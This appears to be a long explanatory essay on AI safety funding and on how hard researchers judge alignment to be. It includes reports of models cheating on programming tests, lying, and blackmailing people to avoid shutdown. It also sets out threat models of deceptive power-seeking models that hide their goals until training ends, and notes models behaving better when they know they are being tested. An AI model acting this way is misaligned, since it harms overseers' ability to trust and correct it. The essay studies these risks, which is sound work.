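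The answer depends on what counts as resources. If AI companies had also spent $2 billion on their own safety research in each year, the total would have grown from $2.57 billion to $3.85 billion, and an extra dollar would have been worth two thirds as much in the later year as in the earlier one. The answer also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. A young field may get more from its second $10 million than from its first, because the first pays for training and offices and the second for research.

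Diminishing returns are a reason to stop giving only if the money would do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming and $6–10 billion on climate change. By that measure, AI safety is now less neglected than factory farming but still more neglected than climate change.

Differences between projects may matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours describes one set of health treatments in which the most cost-effective were about 10 times better than the mean and 60 times better than the median. A funder who could pick projects that well would easily make up for a threefold fall in the average. But picking well is harder in AI safety, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant has prevented, while health researchers can run trials and count the illness a treatment prevents.

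### The first judgements

Total funding was very small in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a quick study by a charity evaluator, found that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. Researchers had sent the Future of Life Institute over 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, far more than was available.

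GiveWell thought it was hard to know in advance whether any of this research would reduce the risk. It was inclined to support more of it because many machine learning experts had signed a letter recommending work on the problem, but few were doing any. Its two main advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, also thought it plausible that progress would help on particular questions, such as how a machine could learn people's values or recognise when it was likely to be wrong.

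The most serious objection was that the work might be too early. If the danger was decades away, others would do the most important research later, when they could see the problem more clearly, and the early work would be wasted. GiveWell answered that many surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs within ten years, and that a mature research field might take years to build.

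GiveWell's staff also ran the Open Philanthropy Project with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. In 2016 the project's director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he rated the problem as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

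Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the danger might arrive sooner, and partly because researchers had described problems to him that they could already work on. One was how to prevent a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them. He also expected that paying people to work on such problems would build up a field of experts, who would be useful even if their first projects were not.

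This last argument makes the decision hard to fault, since almost any grant to a capable researcher adds to the number of experts. Karnofsky did list ways he might be wrong, such as AI companies doing all the necessary work themselves or catastrophic accidents turning out to be easy to prevent. He also worried that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber". To test this, his team asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined, so the 25 were probably less sceptical than the field as a whole.

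### Reviewing MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy soon had to judge the research of one group, MIRI, which had worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, all from its "Agent Foundations" programme on the mathematical theory of reliable reasoning. Open Philanthropy had them reviewed by four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

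Open Philanthropy made the reviews of three papers public. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, had predicted the reviews. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) contains his predictions and a reply to the reviewers.

| Paper | Subject | Soares's odds of a good outside review | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that checks proofs about its own future versions | 10% | An important step that few people could have taken |
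| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical statements nobody has proved | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Prediction when the answers may arrive very late | 8% | Not an important result |

The first paper concerns a program that, before replacing itself with a new version, might try to prove that the new version is safe and will check its own successor just as carefully. Gödel's theorems prevent a sufficiently powerful logical system from proving its own consistency, so the paper uses a tower of systems, each of which can prove the consistency of the one below. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately,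 and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself.

*Inductive Coherence* is about assigning probabilities to questions whose answers are fixed but not yet calculated, such as whether a very distant digit of pi is a 7. Someone who cannot calculate the digit should presumably give a probability of about one in ten. The paper describes a program whose probabilities obey certain rules and eventually settle. One outside reviewer objected that the program would be extraordinarily slow, and that a user who stopped it early could not tell how close its estimate was to the final one. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers added that its guarantees had little to do with safety. The program could assign certainty to a false statement today as long as it would correct the mistake after enough further calculation, so a weaker program that accurately represented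 its own limits might be safer.

Overall, Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the first paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement now matters most, because today's frontier models are all built with deep learning.

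Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It doubted its own assessment, wanted to support people who thought differently from the rest of the field, and credited MIRI with explaining the problem of giving machines the right values before most others took it seriously. After months of review, it had a fairly clear opinion of MIRI's papers, but the size of the grant was still largely a matter of judgement. It thought that someone could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal its attitude.

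MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It replied that the second and third papers had led directly to a more significant result, "logical induction", which combined their advantages in a single method. Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers was over two of his beliefs, that aligning a machine smarter than people would be very hard without a thorough theory of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. Someone who rejected both would have little use for the papers even if every theorem were brilliant.

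Before the reviews, Yudkowsky warned that they might miss what mattered. He expected useful safety techniques to rest on very simple ideas, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but reviewers can react the same way to unimportant work. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence against it, but a funder still needed some way to tell good research from bad.

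The advisers also had reasons to prefer a different approach. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda based on ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work on those problems. Amodei worked at OpenAI, and another adviser worked at Google Brain. But most of the outside academics reached a similar view of the papers without having written a competing agenda. Open Philanthropy also asked for work by newer MIRI staff, partly to avoid papers that Paul Christiano, who tended to be the most favourable of the four advisers, might have helped to write.

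In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. It later added about $2.65 million over two years.

### From "moderately tractable" to a billion dollars a year

In its 2022 profile of AI risk, after six years of recommending work on the problem, 80,000 Hours still called it only moderately tractable and stressed how much experts disagreed. In its current profile, it makes the stronger claim that the work is "neglected and tractable". It says that promising research and policies could make the difference between safety and catastrophe, and warns that there may be little time to develop safeguards. However, its list of objections includes the possibility that the problem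 is extremely difficult to solve.

Tractability in this framework measures how much extra effort achieves, so a problem can be very hard and still be tractable. If doubling the resources lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 19%, the money would probably be well spent, even though the problem would be almost as far from a solution as before. A funder would still need some reason to expect even that one-point reduction.

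By then the largest funder was looking for more work to support. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited technical proposals on the grounds that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Its research areas included experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Nobody could have run such experiments on the much weaker systems of 2016. Researchers now have models that can misbehave in ways worth studying, which is one of the better reasons to think the problem has become more tractable.

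Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported that the funder had committed $352 million to AI safety in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from that year. One gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double what the organization had received in the previous four.

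Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, gave two main reasons for the increase. Transformative AI might arrive within a few years, so useful work had become urgent. She also expected other donors to bring a lot of new money into the field, and organisations need time to hire before they can spend it well. Money today would therefore be worth more than the same amount in two years.

These are arguments about timing and scale. Oehlsen's evidence for tractability is that her staff keep finding projects they want to fund, and she treats the rising sums as a sign of this. But a funder with more money, or one that decides to move faster, will approve more projects even if proposals have not improved.

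A dollar is as valuable now as it was at the beginning only if the problem has become pressing or tractable enough to offset the growth in funding. Suppose the field received $10 million in 2015, which is more than the yearly funding that GiveWell could find. Funding would then have risen 185-fold, so with logarithmic returns the next dollar buys 1/185 as much progress. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of at least 10%. Even if the right figure is now 100%, the problem is at most ten times as pressing, so tractability would have to be more than 18 times as high to offset the rest of the growth in funding. Tractability probably has risen, but nobody has shown that it has risen that much. Coefficient can reasonably reply that it cannot spend today's money in 2015, and that a dollar only has to do more good than it would in another cause.

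Coefficient wants to create organisations as well as fund existing ones. Manifund describes Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched on 9 September, as a call for people to found organisations aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2 million to $20 million to become established, and $20 million to more than $200 million to grow. The top of that range is more than private funders gave to the whole field in some recent years.

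### What limits funders now

Coefficient says that it is limited mainly by staff time. In a spring recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) claimed that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year.

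A reader who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe, and named five organisations, including METR and the fellowship programme MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. The fund hires people for a month or two to compare applications and direct millions of dollars to groups like these. If that works, Coefficient could do the same, and if not, the fund should stop.

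Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants donors other than Coefficient, because its next project is less valuable than others Coefficient could fund, or because it is waiting for another review. In addition, most of the new staff's time would go into "active" grantmaking, in which the funder decides what is missing and looks for someone to build it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* gives the example of writing a plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders. Active grantmaking takes much longer than choosing among applications, and Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to make time for it.

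The reply explains why Coefficient needs staff, but not why grants should be delayed while those staff are busy. Manifund's figures suggest that funders can partly choose how many staff they need. The funders on its list have a total of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. Coefficient, with 75 people, is close to this average. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with roughly one person. Nobody has compared the results of the two approaches.

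Small projects often lack money even when evaluators like them. In one round, the new platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but it had only $1 million and funded 33 projects. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from it. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have cost less than $2 million, under 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to give this year. Coefficient might not share the reviewers' opinion of these projects, and its staff do not have time to find out.

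Large sums are harder to give away because they need large projects. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), agreed that a shortage of staff had held back its grants, but he had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Coefficient now reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This fits safety organisations' reports that experienced researchers and managers are hard to hire.

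Rapid growth also strains the evaluation process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million of grants, more than twice the top of its estimate. Its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications recommended by evaluators did not go ahead. The fund then set up a panel of outside organisations to comment on disputed grants. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which work in the same field as the applicants they are judging.

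### A few donors, and what they own

Coefficient provides more than half of the private money expected in 2026 and also advises dozens of other funders on AI safety, according to Muehlhauser. If its staff think an approach is hopeless, researchers who favour it may have few other places to seek funding. MIRI could have been in this position in 2016 if Open Philanthropy had not allowed for the possibility that it was wrong.

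The number of funders has grown faster than the number of independent sources of money. Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn provided most of the rest. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons.

There are signs that funding is becoming less dependent on a single donor. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the year before, although this total covers all its causes. Manifund reports that no single donor dominates the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

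Astralis has this rule because much of the new money is likely to come from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of this would go to AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. For example, Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

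Some funders are already linked to AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the others. All four have links to funders on Manifund's list, which includes the Center under its new name, Macroscopic. The OpenAI Foundation is similarly linked to OpenAI through its large stake in the company.

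A fall in AI share prices could leave safety organisations that rely on such donors short of money just after they have hired new staff. More worryingly, donors who own shares could lose money if their grantees persuade governments to slow AI down, so these donors have a reason to prefer research that makes AI products safer over campaigns to restrict them. They do not necessarily act on it. Tallinn, for one, supports speed limits on AI development, which could well make AI companies less valuable.

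Safety funding that rises and falls with the AI industry also has an advantage. If AI companies become more valuable because their systems are more powerful, the funding will grow when the danger does. A crash would be a problem mainly if capabilities kept improving afterwards.

Coefficient has tried to remove one conflict of interest. In October 2026 it announced that when it and Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with no role in AI policy. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Coefficient will therefore not profit from regulations that help those companies, but the policy does not cover shares its donors hold personally.

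### Work that is easy to measure

Some critics worry that funders favour research whose results they can check. Open Philanthropy showed a sign of this in 2016, when it told MIRI that later renewals would probably require, among other possibilities, a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for its research. An experiment on today's models gives a result within months that other researchers can repeat, while a theory of how to control a superintelligence may produce no results for years, and nobody can test it on a real one. Funders who want evidence of progress will therefore tend to support the experiment, even if the theory matters more.

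Recent grantmaking addresses part of this criticism. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals for theoretical work and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", as well as for many kinds of experiment. Coefficient's largest grant for AI safety went to Resolution, a new organisation that plans rigorous research on alignment. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* goes further and limits technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. However, open calls do not guarantee that theory will get much money, and very few people are employed to work on it.

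Funders can also mistake a group's appeal to later funders for evidence that its work helped. In 2023, four of Manifund's grantmakers gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire budget for such grants so far. The calculation shows that the four spotted a group that a larger funder would later want to support, but not that the group made AI safer. If small funders choose projects that Coefficient will like and then count its funding as success, they will repeat its mistakes as well as its good choices.

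Faster decisions leave less time to notice such mistakes. Coefficient approved its $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. In 2016, Open Philanthropy consulted 12 reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000. That long review did not settle how valuable MIRI's research was, so deciding quickly may do less harm than it seems to. Tsimerman also has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which a funder can verify quickly. The medal is good evidence that he can do difficult mathematics and recruit others who can, but his institute still has to find out whether such mathematics will help people control AI.

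## How hard do AI researchers think it is?

In large surveys in both 2022 and 2023, 57% of machine-learning researchers said that alignment is harder than other problems in AI. People who work on alignment are more divided. Some think nobody will solve it in time, and some think existing methods will be enough. Others expect steady experiments to solve it eventually, but say those experiments have not yet reached the hardest part.

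### Three surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has helped run three surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, from 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023.

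The surveys presented alignment through Stuart Russell's argument that a machine's utility function may not match human values, and that a highly capable machine will try to keep existing and acquire resources whatever its task. It may also push anything its function leaves out to an extreme, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then answered the question "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" by choosing one of five answers from "much easier" to "much harder". They also rated the problem's importance and the value of working on it today, and separately said whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority.

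| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Alignment is "harder" or "much harder" than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Safety research deserves "more" or "much more" priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

AI researchers' opinions changed between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They changed little over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought AI risk to the attention of newspapers and governments.

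In 2016, 63% of respondents thought working on alignment was less valuable than working on other AI problems, and 8% thought it was more valuable. By 2022 those figures were 40% and 27%. In 2023, 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

Researchers can give these answers and still want more safety research. The survey defined safety research to include policy and, for some respondents, reducing bias in AI models. Someone can also think a problem is important but doubt that another researcher would make much difference to it now. Karnofsky had this doubt before he made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy.

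### What the answers can show

The surveys are good evidence that concern about alignment extends well beyond the people paid to work on it, but weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Few respondents can have tried to solve it, since only 1.5% of papers at three leading conferences in 2023 were about safety. People with strong opinions about AI risk may also have been more likely to reply.

The question about difficulty compares alignment with other AI problems, so the answers can change when those problems get easier, even if alignment doesn't. A researcher who thought in 2016 that alignment was about as hard as machine translation might have called it "much harder" in 2023 only because translation had become easy. Russell's argument also describes a machine with an explicit utility function, whereas the companies' main difficulty today is that training may give a model goals that nobody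 wrote down.

Small changes in wording made large differences elsewhere in the surveys. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

The answers about control were also inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the average answer was 16.2%. They asked another group about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and the average was 19.4%. The second outcome cannot be more likely, since it is one way for the first to happen. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups this large (1,321 and 661 people in 2023),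 though AI Impacts suggested that noise might explain the same pattern in 2022, because different people answered each question. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The answers about priority are also out of date. Respondents wanted more safety research than there was in 2023, but private funders alone now expect to spend about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, which some respondents might think is enough.

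### Asking people closer to the problem

Two surveys from 2025 covered more than whether experts were worried. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists chose the areas they knew and rated the importance and tractability of particular lines of research, such as methods of supervising AI systems. These ratings are more useful to a funder than answers to one question about alignment as a whole. However, the survey defined severe harm as at least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, so a high rating could reflect concern about something much smaller than losing control of a superintelligence.

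*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said that current methods do not lead to general AI, and another that the real danger was unethical corporations. A third said that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. These experts disagree about what is coming, so a question about how hard it will be to control would mean something different to each.

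In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit on existential risk agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The comparable median among published machine-learning researchers in 2023 was 5%, but that figure covered only AI and the next 100 years. Much of the gap comes from who answered, since people who think the danger is small rarely work on it for a living. One critic complained that the organisers had invited mostly people from one school of thought.

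The same group leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, while 73% wanted more spent on the risk that people use AI to seize power. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of much more money. The questions were about where to put extra resources, and some respondents said they had answered according to how neglected each area was, so these results don't show that they thought the technical problem was easy. Respondents leaned towards spending more on the risk from misaligned AI if they expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032, and less if they expected it later.

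### Too hard to solve in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the bleakest of the main positions. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They point out that training only adjusts a model until it behaves as its developers want, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They argue that evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food but produced a species that enjoys artificial sweeteners. They also compare the problem to launching a space probe, because engineers cannot reach a probe after launch to repair a mistake.

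Yudkowsky and Soares think people need far more time to solve the problem than AI companies will give them, though they do not claim that it is impossible in principle. They want governments to use an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from research to advocacy because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

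Their argument depends heavily on people having only one attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks they will have many. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his reasons: new models are expensive, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everybody. He therefore thinks developers can make mistakes and learn from them.

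That describes the past few years well, but progress could speed up when AI systems do most of the research. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If he is right, developers may have time to learn from only a few more generations of models.

### Unsolved but open to experiment

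Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are already fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he compares what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and a typical person would each want after ideal reflection. He would find it a close decision which set of wishes to choose, but would probably choose Claude's.

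Hubinger is still very worried, because he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. When a model is less capable than its supervisors, they can read a record of what it did, decide whether it misbehaved and correct it. A more capable model could do things too complicated for them to judge. Hubinger says this has not really happened yet. People sometimes need AI to help them read a record, but only because it is long.

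A model must also behave well for the right reasons, or it may behave badly where nobody is checking. At the start of 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

- Learning to predict huge amounts of text might be enough to produce a misaligned model. He gave this 5–10% in 2024 and has lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models trained in this way have continued to behave like predictors, without goals of their own.
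- Further training with rewards might bring out a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate. He gave this 10–15%. It has happened, but the models gave themselves away, for example by writing down their bad intentions in their reasoning.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce a model that seeks power. He gave this 20–25%, and still considers it the most worrying.

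The third danger would begin with training on long tasks. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so the training rewards a model for acquiring them. With enough of it, the model may develop long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ends, so that nobody changes those goals. Further training wouldn't correct them, because the model's behaviour would already look good. When Hubinger wrote, companies had done little training of this kind, so the absence of power-seeking models was only weak evidence against the danger.

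He gave a new figure only for the first danger, which he had always thought the least likely. He thinks the overall problem is roughly as hard as the Apollo programme, much harder than inventing the steam engine and probably easier than settling P versus NP. He recommends building small models that misbehave in known ways, to test whether researchers can detect and fix the misbehaviour. He also wants more research on reading models' internal processes, since a clever model may get better at appearing aligned without getting better at hiding those processes.

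Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". In early 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Companies were relying much more on rewards to train models, and the new models cheated on programming tests, lied and blackmailed people in experiments to avoid being shut down.

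Over the rest of the year, Anthropic's models did much better on automated audits. In these audits, one AI system puts the model in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second system then judges the conversation. Anthropic also added training examples and rewards aimed at the behaviour behind the blackmail, which fell to almost nothing in later models. Leike considers it important that such simple measures worked.

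An audit can catch only misbehaviour that the auditor can provoke and the judge can recognise. A model might also behave better because it realises it is being tested. Leike's team examined the internals of its models to estimate the size of this effect and concluded that it explained only a small part of the improvement, though he could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

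Leike agrees with Hubinger that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. But he thinks people only need to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, then let it work on aligning a superintelligence. People could check its work because alignment research is their own field. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

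Hubinger supports this plan but doubts that it lets people avoid the hard parts, since they might have to solve some of them to make the automated researcher trustworthy. A race between companies might also leave too little time for it. One of Leike's readers argued that science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. If the shared mistake is a subtle error of judgement, checking the work with more copies will not help much.

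### Easier than feared, or the wrong question

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that AI systems are in some ways much easier to control than people. Developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, and can test copies of it as often as they like, which no parent or employer can do with a person. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They are right about this access, but being able to change every number is much less useful if nobody knows what most of them do.

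Language models have also eased the worry that machines might never learn human values. Prominent researchers were still debating this in 2019, since the leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Models trained on human writing learned a lot about those values without anyone having to specify them. According to Transformer, this is one reason some researchers are now more relaxed. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, without assuming any further progress on alignment.

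However, understanding human values is different from acting on them. A fraudster, for example, needs to understand what victims want. Leike says it would be fairly easy to make an equally intelligent but evil version of Claude. Learning from human writing therefore makes it easier to teach models good behaviour, but does not guarantee that they will behave well.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to how others frame the problem. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that developers cannot build all of a system's safety into the model, because safety depends on how people use the system and what surrounds it. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank can still stop the fraud. They think people should keep control of AI as they do with other technologies, by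 limiting what systems may do, monitoring them and making society more resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a further essay with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow, and they expect AI's effects to be limited by how slowly people and organisations change. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could get round any filter or inspector. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a system is coming, and someone can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's advice for today's systems without accepting their forecast.

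### Comparing the probabilities

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

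*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also thinks the risk from existing models is low. This is consistent with his 10% estimate, which is about systems that do not exist yet, including ones that might improve themselves. Maxwell describes the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's own post did not include that condition.

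The best-known estimates are hard to compare because they are about different events.

| Who | When | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median machine-learning author | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 5–8% |
| Median of 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
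| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over within a year | about 10% |

None of these figures measures how hard the problem is. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everybody would die as a result. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of extinction. Somebody who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in that time, but sees only a 20% chance of losing control, also gets 10% if the last figure stays the same, despite being more optimistic about alignment.

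The estimates also depend on how much people do to reduce the danger. Christiano thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers did not slow down to take precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts Christiano's estimate at a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. People who hold such views are optimistic about what research could achieve but much less optimistic that it will get the time and money.

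According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But the methods would not be independent if they all relied on people being able to tell whether a model had behaved well.

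### Does success now predict success later?

Hubinger, Leike and Garriga-Alonso largely agree about today's models, but they disagree more about whether good behaviour that people can check is evidence about systems they cannot check. A beginner can see that a chess program has made an illegal move, but cannot tell a brilliant sacrifice from a deliberate blunder. Even after watching the program make legal moves for years, the beginner would not know whether it was trying to win.

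Those who expect success to continue point out that AI has changed gradually, so developers can adjust their safeguards with each new model. According to one reply to Hubinger, older theories predicted that intelligent machines would pursue a goal ruthlessly, but language models turned out to behave more like a crowd of people. A theory that was wrong about the first capable systems deserves less trust about later ones. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated much the same point in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that an important crux between them is how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem "pretty nice".

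Hubinger expects a change because a language model can imitate many characters, and training favours the ones that do its tasks well. A weak model imitates a real superintelligence badly, so it may do better as a robot from science fiction. Fictional robots do things like blackmail, which is easy to notice. As models become more capable, training may start to favour characters based on the model's predictions of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned superintelligence would presumably hide its misalignment. Removing the fictional villains would then provide little evidence about the more dangerous characters. This mechanism is plausible, but Hubinger offers it as an argument about future models and has not observed it.

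The 2025 results that Leike describes are the best evidence for the optimists. Some researchers had predicted that heavier training with rewards would make models deceptive. Early models seemed to confirm this, but fairly simple measures then reversed much of the trend. The prediction could have come true but mostly did not, at least for models that people could still understand.

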